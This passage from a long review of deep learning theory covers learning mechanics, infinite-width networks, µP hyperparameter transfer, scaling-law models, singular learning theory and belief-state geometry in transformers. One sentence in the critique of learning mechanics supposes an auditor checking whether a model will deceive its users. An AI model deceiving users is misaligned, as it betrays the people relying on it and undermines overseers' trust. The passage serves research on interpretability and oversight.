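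Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues cite several papers from 2026 which argue that the field's claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and useful in practice. To make a claim that an algorithm aligns with a network falsifiable, researchers would specify before the experiment what kind of map is permitted, which range of inputs it covers and how accurate it must be. Repeating every test on a network with random weights would also help. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps would have failed that check, because they scored just as well on models that had learned nothing.

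Reproducibility depends on access to the network as well as on method. Any researcher can retrain the clock-arithmetic network and check its explanation, but outsiders can't check the Dallas graph because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

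## Mathematical theories of how networks learn

Even a perfect explanation of a trained network would leave open why training produced that network and not another. Researchers found the waves in clock-arithmetic networks by inspecting finished weights, and only later derived some of them from gradient descent. Simon and colleagues, a group of fourteen theorists, want to start with training. They call their proposed theory learning mechanics because training moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move an object through physical space.

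They argue from five kinds of progress that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and other networks become simple as their size goes to infinity. Certain overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple empirical laws. Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change as a network grows. Networks trained in different ways also often form similar representations. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Jamie Simon's research, he and Daniel Kunin said the five began as advice to young researchers, written during a retreat. The group later decided each piece of advice had enough successes behind it to count as evidence. The list is therefore a selection of what has worked, and Kunin said it was not a comprehensive review.

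The finished theory is supposed to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Most of these requirements overlap with the tests of derivation, prediction and stated limits. To be comprehensive, a single theory should also cover the training process, the final weights and the hidden representations (the activations of the layers between input and output). To be useful, it should, among other things, reduce trial and error in setting up training and give AI safety work a firmer basis. No existing result comes close to meeting all seven requirements.

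### A network that learns one thing at a time

The simplest solvable case is a network without the nonlinear rule. With two layers, its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights. The two layers are equivalent to one, but training them is more complicated than training one because their weights multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2014) gives formulas for the whole course of training.

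They divided the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent components, each with a strength s. (In the language of linear algebra, these are the singular vectors and singular values of the input–output correlations.) In data about living things, the distinction between plants and animals would be a strong component, since it affects many properties at once, while the distinction between two kinds of finch would be a weak one. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the components. Each component then develops separately and depends on one number in each layer, p and q, whose product a = pq must grow to s. If the loss is ½(s − pq)² and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

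τ dp/dt = q(s − a)

τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is tiny, speeds up as a increases, and stops when a reaches s. Starting from a₀, the component reaches half its final size at time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final size at about 1.04τ, and a component of strength 1 does so at about 3.45τ. The stages hardly overlap, since the weaker component has reached less than 1% of its final size when the stronger one is half complete.

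This order results from having two layers. With one layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and every component would be half learned at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength. Theorists have since found that extra layers, smaller starting weights and noisier training all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. Ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, which may help them learn real patterns before noise.

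The same equations show that the difference between p² and q² never changes, because both grow at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. This follows from a symmetry, since doubling p and halving q leaves the output unchanged. ReLU networks have a similar symmetry, and Simon and colleagues report that theorists have used it to find quantities that stay constant in them when the training steps are very small and drift predictably in ordinary training. This is a rare case in which a proof extends a result about internals from a toy model to realistic networks. The result constrains the sizes of weights in neighbouring layers but doesn't explain what the weights compute, and the linear toy model can't contain an induction head or a car detector.

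### Networks of infinite width

Nobody can follow billions of weights one at a time. Physicists have the same problem with the molecules of a gas, and they solve it by supposing that the number of molecules is infinite, which leads to simple laws that also hold well for real gases. Theorists of deep learning do this with the number of neurons in a layer. Take a network with n hidden neurons and output

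f(x) = (1/√n) [c₁ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + cₙReLU(wₙ · x)]

Without the factor 1/√n, the output would grow without limit as neurons were added. With 10,000 neurons, the factor is 0.01. Training can then raise the output by 1 by changing each neuron's term by only 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million neurons, a change of 0.001 is enough. At infinite width, the weights barely move, but the output can still change as much as the task requires.

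Because the weights stay so close to their starting values θ₀, a linear approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The approximation is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the input. Training then depends on a quantity that Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

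The kernel measures how much correcting the output for one example changes the output for another. Suppose the output for x′ is too high by 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and K(x, x′) is 0.5. One step of gradient descent on x′, with half the squared error as the loss, lowers the output for x by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Since the kernel stays fixed, training amounts to a form of linear regression, and theorists can calculate which function the network will learn and how large its errors on new data will be from the architecture and the data.

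This theory is impressive, but it doesn't explain how networks develop internal features. In the networks it describes, the hidden activations stay almost where they were before training, when the weights were random, so the network learns no features. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named this the "lazy" regime. The theory's formulas also tend to overestimate how much data real networks need. They may be more useful for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, since some evidence suggests that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning.

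The result is different if the output has the factor 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, each term then has to change by 1 to raise the output by 1. The weights have to change a lot however wide the network is, and the hidden activations change with them. Theorists call this the "rich" regime.

Chizat and colleagues showed that a network of ordinary size can be in either regime. In a version of their experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons. When its output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. An interpretability researcher would find the three directions in the network with the small multiplier, and almost nothing but random weights in the one with the large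 multiplier. A single number that the programmer chose before training can therefore determine whether a network has any learned structure to find.

Much of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather forecast on a grid approximates continuous air, and that making the network bigger mainly reduces the error. They admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise, and they say that a benefit of finite size that can't be had in any other way would refute it.

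The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with superposition. If the width goes to infinity while the number of features stays fixed, every feature can have its own direction. To keep superposition in the limit, the number of features would have to grow with the width. Theorists study joint limits, in which several quantities grow together, such as the amount of data and the number of weights in a fixed ratio. Simon and colleagues think such limits are probably necessary to explain scaling laws.

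### Settings that carry over to larger models

The theory of infinitely wide networks has had one clear practical success, which is in choosing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. The best values for a small model are often bad for a large one, and a large model is too expensive to train repeatedly.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu asked how each setting should depend on width. They wrote the learning rate, for example, as

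η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and looked for exponents c that keep training stable and useful at infinite width. Every workable choice led to one of two outcomes. Either the features freeze, as in the lazy regime, or they go on changing. They named the choice that lets features change the Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, made it into a method: engineers find good settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. In tests on transformers, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual rules, but under µP it stayed nearly the same.

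In the Imbue interview, Simon compared this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stresses change with size. µP identifies the quantities to hold constant. He also said the method was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that some form of it is now part of how people think about scaling up.

The theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. Its results apply to infinite width, while the usefulness of a small test model depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width increases. Later research suggests that a few statistics of the network settle early as width increases and largely determine the best settings. Engineers might have found the same rules by experiment or from simple rough arguments, but they had been training networks of different widths for years and learned which rule to try from the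 theory.

Another result explains a rule that engineers already used. If they double both the learning rate and the number of examples in each step, and take half as many steps, training follows nearly the same path. Theorists derive this by treating training as a continuous process with random noise, where the amount of noise depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the number of examples in each step. For the more elaborate learning rules commonly used to train language models, similar reasoning implies that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the number of examples in each step.

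### Laws that came before their explanations

Some regularities in training surprised theorists. If the loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x shrinks towards the minimum at 0. With a curvature of 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x swings back and forth across the minimum, moving farther away each time. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at λ = 2/η, which is 200 here.

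Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training can succeed at the boundary. When they used the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Other theorists have since explained why it stays, by showing that the swings push the weights towards regions where the loss is less curved. Why the curvature rises in the first place is known only for simplified networks, including deep linear ones.

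The scaling laws are more famous and less well understood. For a network with N weights, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/N^α, and similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation. The exponents are small. In the Pythia models, α is about 0.083, so halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights. Companies use such laws to decide how to spend their computing budgets, even without a settled explanation for them. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents in advance as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. The account based on overlapping features is one of several candidates.

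### Discrete skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive scaling laws from the idea that networks learn in indivisible pieces, or "quanta", such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. They assume that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used quanta first. They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common quantum matters for a fraction of the data proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

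Suppose each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. Missing skills then add to the loss just as dropped features do under weak superposition, and a network that has learned the n most common skills has an excess loss proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as 1/N^α. Suppose also that the network must see a skill in some minimum number of examples to learn it. With D examples, n is then limited to about D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)). The model therefore relates two exponents that researchers can measure separately.

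Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the jumps added up to a smooth curve close to the predicted law. This shows that smooth scaling can hide abrupt learning, though the data was built to have separate subtasks with power-law frequencies.

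The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those for which the loss had similar gradients, on the assumption that the model was using the same skill. Many of the groups made sense, including one that consisted of continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and count this as agreement. But the exponent for how loss falls with model size is the steepness of this slope minus 1, which is 0.24 rather than 0.08. With an exponent of 0.24, halving the loss would take about 18 times as many weights, instead of 4,200 times as many. The test can't distinguish between these exponents, so it does little to support the theory.

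They also report that for most words the loss improved gradually as models grew, which the theory can explain only by supposing that each prediction depends on many skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that their model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn n skills is proportional to n under some learning rules, but doesn't claim that this is a complete explanation either.

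If the quantization model were right, interpretability researchers would only have to list a network's skills to understand it, and a larger network would have the same list with more entries at the end. Michaud, who also co-wrote the learning mechanics paper, suggested with his colleagues that such a list could connect the details of training to the overall loss, as statistical physics connects the motion of molecules to temperature.

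### Exponents from the text itself

A more precise prediction came in February 2026. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words influence one another less as they get further apart. In their data, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as 1/n^β. A training set of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P, which drowns out any correlation smaller than that. A network can therefore make use of earlier text only up to a distance n*, where the two are equal:

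n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

They also measured how much the earlier text helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n^γ. Putting n* into this expression gives an excess loss proportional to

1/P^(γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185, which means that ten times as much text should reduce the excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Transformers that the team trained on each dataset improved at the predicted rates, within the margins of error, over most of the range. The theory also predicts how the loss at each distance depends on the amount of data, and after rescaling, the separate curves nearly coincided.

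No other theory of scaling has done as well on real text without adjustable parameters, but this one has two weaknesses. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated it from the losses of trained networks, so they needed a good model before they could predict the exponent. Several architectures gave consistent values, however, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests were also small. The useful distance n* reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read passages of 100,000 or more.

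The derivation assumes that networks quickly learn to use whatever text is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, such as those the neural tangent kernel describes. Apart from this assumption, the formula contains nothing about the network. Two models could have entirely different circuits and the same exponent, so the theory could be completely right without helping to explain how either model works.

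Most accounts of neural scaling laws trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. A power law in the data may be enough to produce a scaling law, but it may not be necessary. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks on sequences such as random walks on graphs, which needn't contain an explicit power law, and still found power-law scaling.

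### Hidden representations and what they mean

Learning mechanics includes some laws about hidden representations. When a network learns to sort images into classes, the activations in its last hidden layer end up in tight clusters, one for each class. The centres of the clusters are all equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have derived this arrangement, known as neural collapse, from the loss function and a mild pressure towards small weights.

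In the first layer, the weights come to respond most strongly to the directions in the input that have the most effect on the output. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues expressed this in 2024 as a formula:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

where the gradient is now with respect to the input. The formula is inexact and has only partial explanations, but it often predicts the most important directions in the first layer very well.

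These results describe the shape of the representations but not their meaning. Neural collapse would look the same if the classes were breeds of dog or types of cloud. Simon and colleagues accept this limit, and point out that nobody can write down a mathematical function that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people invented deep learning.

They therefore propose a division of labour, in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. Simon told Imbue that it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. Physicists of deep learning could test interpretability researchers' assumptions, such as that features are directions, that only a few are active at once, and that complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones.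 They could also find out when training leads to these properties. Interpretability researchers, in turn, would find phenomena for the physicists to explain. Induction heads and the circle of months have already prompted such theoretical work.

Comparing learning theory to physics and interpretability to biology is appealing, but it overstates how advanced both fields are. Biologists can rely on physics that was largely complete before they needed it. Interpretability researchers, as Sharkey and colleagues complained in 2025, have had little they could easily use from theories of learning. The most important missing link is a definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list among ten open problems. Theorists agree only on a minimal definition of feature learning, which requires a network's hidden activations to change during training. This definition separates the rich regime from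 the lazy one, but it is far from enough to decide whether a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another problem on the list is to find a theory of natural data. A network's features must come largely from what it trains on, so a theory that leaves out the structure of language or images can't predict them. Simon and colleagues hope that a few statistics of the data will be enough. The solved cases are encouraging. The order in which a two-layer linear network learns depends on the data only through correlations, and Cagnetta and colleagues need just two exponents to predict the rate at which loss falls. But nobody knows which statistics of English would imply that a model trained on it should contain an induction head, let alone plan its rhymes in advance.

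### Answers to sceptics

Many people in the field doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible or worth the effort, partly because able researchers have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that theorists can now test an idea by experiment within days or hours, and that many more people are working on the problem. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop, and that engineering has preceded theory before, as with steam engines.

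Others object that the networks theorists can solve are far too simple to reveal much about a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, and they expect "local theories" of particular parts to be useful before then. Hyperparameter transfer supports this expectation. But their requirements include a single picture, which a set of local theories wouldn't provide, and they have no argument that the local theories will eventually fit together.

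They argue that deep learning needs a psychology as well as a physics and a biology, in reply to people who say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. They tell those who would prefer a theory of data that both kinds of theory are necessary. They also consider whether AI systems will work out the theory before people do, but think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help. They argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that people can understand. They also say that theory is already useful, but this will persuade only readers who are impressed by its uses so far.

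Those uses are the weakest part of the case. Apart from hyperparameter transfer, learning mechanics has mostly explained what researchers had already observed, such as the edge of stability and the scaling laws. The prediction of how the loss curves for TinyStories would line up is an exception. It is normal for a young science to explain known facts first, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. Still, the evidence for the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that there will be some mathematical theory of training.

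Another criticism is that the programme's goals are too modest. Its proponents want to predict averages over many weights and many examples, not to find the algorithm that any one network has learned. Those averages are enough for an engineer choosing a learning rate, but an auditor checking whether a particular model will deceive its users has to look for rare behaviour in one set of weights, which an average can easily hide.

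## Statistical theories of which structures a network forms

Learning mechanics doesn't yet predict which algorithm a network will learn or what its activations will represent. Two theories from outside deep learning address those questions more directly. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models in general. It concerns which of several possible solutions a learner reaches as it sees more data. Computational mechanics began as a way to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and it concerns what a predictor needs to track.

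### The volume of a solution

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, if two weights u and v affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Much of classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different result. Statisticians call models that break this assumption singular, and neural networks are among them.

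Watanabe's theory measures this redundancy by volume. Near a minimum of the loss, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. With two weights, u and v, and a loss of u² + v², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)² instead, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller removes 99% of the disc's area but only 90% of the strip's.

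Each independent direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, λ. A direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds 1/4, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has a λ of d/2, and a network's is lower. λ therefore measures a solution's complexity in terms of how precisely the weights must be set to achieve it.

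A Bayesian learner doesn't choose one setting of the weights. It spreads probability over all of them and revises the probabilities as examples arrive. The probability near a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F, the free energy, is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of examples and L is the solution's average loss on them. The first term measures the solution's errors and grows in proportion to n. The second measures its complexity. With n examples, it is possible to distinguish settings whose losses differ by about 1/n. The settings that still fit take up a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is the second term, λ ln n. The formula leaves out some smaller terms.

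If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable. *Patterning* (2026) presents this as the way Bayesian learning selects among different algorithms that fit the data equally well. If the losses differ, the choice depends on n. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 50. After 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,046 and 1,361, so the simpler solution is far more probable. After 100,000, they are about 10,058 and 9,576, and the more accurate one is. The two are equal when

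0.01n = 45 ln n

which happens at about 48,600 examples. Only 1,000 examples later, the free energies differ by 9, which makes the more accurate solution nearly 9,000 times as probable as the simpler one. The learner therefore switches abruptly although the data arrive steadily.

The free energy formula gives a reason for networks to learn in stages, starting with rough, simple solutions. Deep linear networks behave similarly, but the formula doesn't require the network to be linear. Using it requires knowing the loss and coefficient of each solution. To predict which algorithm a language model will learn, a theorist would need a list of the possible algorithms and their coefficients, and nobody has such a list.

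### Stages in small transformers

Researchers can at least estimate the coefficient of the solution a network has reached. In a method that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced, the weights wander at random near their trained values, while one force pulls them towards lower loss and another pulls them back to where they started. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

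where β sets how strongly the loss constrains the wandering. If many directions make no difference, the weights can move a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training two small networks, one of which was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the curve of the estimate levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

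In the first 900 steps, the model learned which words tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens and had begun to use positional information. Heads that attend to the previous token formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads that depend on them had formed by step 17,000. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage. They found similar stages when they retrained the model from different random weights.

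The second network, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples and guess the average, then learned to use them. Later it got worse at handling unusually large inputs, while many weights in its final layers went to zero and the estimated coefficient fell.

Developmental interpretability studies a network by following how its structure forms, and Barez and colleagues list it as one of six orientations in the field. It is attractive because the coefficient can reveal a change without anyone knowing what to look for. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, could follow the clock-arithmetic circuit as it grew only because they had already worked it out. But a change in the coefficient doesn't identify what has formed. Hoogland and colleagues recognised the induction heads because others had described them, and they chose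 their other measurements after finding the stages, which made it easier to find measurements that matched.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learners, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single setting of the weights. Gradient descent doesn't compare the volumes of distant solutions, and it may never reach a better solution if every route there passes through higher loss. The formula also depends on the number of examples, while Hoogland and colleagues measured progress in training steps. They call the connection an analogy and say that the general relation is not yet understood.

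The usual reply, set out in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), is to treat the Bayesian learner as an idealised model of training, derive predictions from it, and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way. This is a legitimate way to use a theorem, but the support for any claim about real networks then has to come from the experiments.

Some results are encouraging. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied small autoencoders based on the toy model of superposition. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent jumped between ways of arranging the features, and the estimated learning coefficient changed suddenly at the jumps. In larger networks, researchers can observe only the training run and have no Bayesian calculation to compare it with.

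The falls in the coefficient are harder to judge. In the standard transition, the loss falls and the coefficient rises. The theory also allows the coefficient to fall, because a network could lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of these falls an open problem. Since the theory permits both rises and falls, a curve that shows both isn't much of a test. A stronger test would be to take a network whose solutions nobody has worked out beforehand and predict when a particular transition will occur, as in the example with 48,600 examples.

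### Billion-weight models

The coefficient also has a practical meaning, which researchers have tested on larger models. Companies often shrink a model by rounding its weights to a coarse grid. If the grid has spacing h, rounding moves d weights around within a cell of volume roughly h^d. For the loss to stay within ε, that cell must fit into the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. It follows that each weight needs roughly

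(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. If λ is d/2, making the tolerance a thousand times stricter takes about five more bits per weight. If λ is only d/10, it takes one.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared the two quantities at many points in the training of the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer grids. Over much of training the relation was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in their main results, though the fits leave out some checkpoints. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) Nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large, so the comparison is a useful independent check on the estimates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. The researchers warn that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings.

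A more demanding test is whether the coefficient is related to circuits. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first identified a circuit in Pythia-1B that matches closing brackets to opening ones, made up of 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and layers of neurons). Removing the part of the activations that tracks open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference. They then measured the shape of the loss around every component's weights at 154 points in training.

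They found that the standard estimation method, at its usual settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Earlier estimates for models of this size may therefore measure something other than the shape of the loss near the trained weights, even if they correlate with compressibility.

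Ji and colleagues limited their own measurements to a region where the predictions barely changed. At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated coefficients tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets, where they hadn't identified a circuit. During training, changes in a simpler quantity, the average curvature of the loss, correlated with changes in a component's effect, typically at 0.51. But the correlation was 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the median effect of all the components, so most of the association was a trend shared by the whole model.

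The learning coefficient itself did worse on the circuit's own components. Ji and colleagues' closest measure of it, which roughly counts the constrained directions, tracked changes in the effect of components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). The circuit's components grew more influential along directions that were already constrained, which a count doesn't register. The count also kept rising as the researchers increased the resolution, and it never settled on a single value at any resolution they could reach. Within the region they studied, curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, leaving little for the more elaborate geometry that distinguishes Watanabe's theory. That is in tension with Hoogland and colleagues' earlier finding that curvature alone missed the stage boundaries in their small regression model. Ji and colleagues studied only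 one model and one artificial task, but theirs is the most direct test so far, and it doesn't support using the coefficient to find circuits.

### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

Computational mechanics starts from the data. Suppose a hidden process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The process has three states, one for each of these steps that could come next. Someone who knows the process but not its current state can only assign a probability to each state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief state.

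At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Say the first digit is a 1. The process can't have been about to produce its fixed 0, it would certainly have produced a 1 if the fixed 1 was due, and it would have done so half the time if the random digit was due. The probability is therefore 2/3 that the random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second digit is a 0, both possibilities remain and are now equally likely: either that was the random digit and the fixed 0 follows, or it was the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 follows. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and a digit x arrives, the new list is

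η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

where Tₓ holds, for every pair of states, the probability of producing x while moving from one to the other.

After 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. After 1 and then 0, it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose information it needs one step later. So the theory implies that a network trained only to predict the next token must keep the whole belief state if it is to predict as well as possible.

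Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each new token moves the point by a fixed rule. In a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, every token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. After one token there are three possible copies, after two there are nine, after three there are 27, and so on without end. The points that a predictor can reach form a fractal, a figure that contains smaller versions of itself. Anyone who knows the process can draw this fractal without examining a neural network.

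### A fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this calculation for Mess3, then trained a transformer on sequences from the process. They recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that came closest to the three correct probabilities. When plotted, these sums formed the fractal.

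Unlike the waves in clock arithmetic or the circle of months, this was an intricate shape that the researchers computed from the data alone before looking for it. That order is unusual in the study of network internals. Adam Shai, a former neuroscientist, had come across computational mechanics about a decade earlier. He had tried several times to apply it to brain recordings and, he later wrote, "completely failed each time".

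To check that regression with 64 activations couldn't simply produce any shape they wanted, the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, where the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal took shape gradually during training, so it wasn't built into the architecture.

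Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its belief states and next-token probabilities determine each other, so any network with accurate outputs must contain the same shape. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a process that produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-digit forecasts (0.31). The researchers could recover these belief states only by combining the activations of all the layers. The theory permits this because the last layer needs to hold only the forecast for the next digit.

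Computational mechanics describes the information an ideal predictor needs but not how a network stores it, so it doesn't explain why the representation is linear. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-digit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Something about gradient descent leads to linear representations. The 2024 experiments also didn't establish how the network updates its belief states.

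### From one hidden process to several

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how transformers update their beliefs. After the attention step, but before the layer of neurons, a transformer trained on Mess3 contains a different fractal from the predicted one. An ideal predictor revises its belief one token at a time, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once, with less weight on distant ones. The paper derives the intermediate fractal by calculating the best update attention can make under this constraint. This connects the theory to the architecture, although the researchers had seen the fractal before they explained it.

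A later, stronger prediction concerned how networks track the many things in the world that change more or less separately. A predictor could track them jointly or one by one. For five independent processes with three hidden dimensions each, a joint belief has to cover all 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which takes 242 dimensions because the probabilities add up to 1. Five separate beliefs take only two dimensions each, or 10 in all. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five such processes, merging the five outputs at every step into one of 432 tokens so that nothing in the data marked the separate parts.

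The networks' activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. Networks with enough room for the joint version gave similar results, so lack of space wasn't the cause. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks still learned the separate version first and added dimensions later. This partly explains why networks have features at all, by deriving them from the structure of the data. Unlike in superposition, the subspaces don't overlap. It is unclear how the two arrangements are related when thousands of processes share one layer.

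### Large models and the process behind language

The networks in these experiments saw only artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regression on the activations after that point recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with those from another sequence, the predictions shifted to match the new beliefs. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

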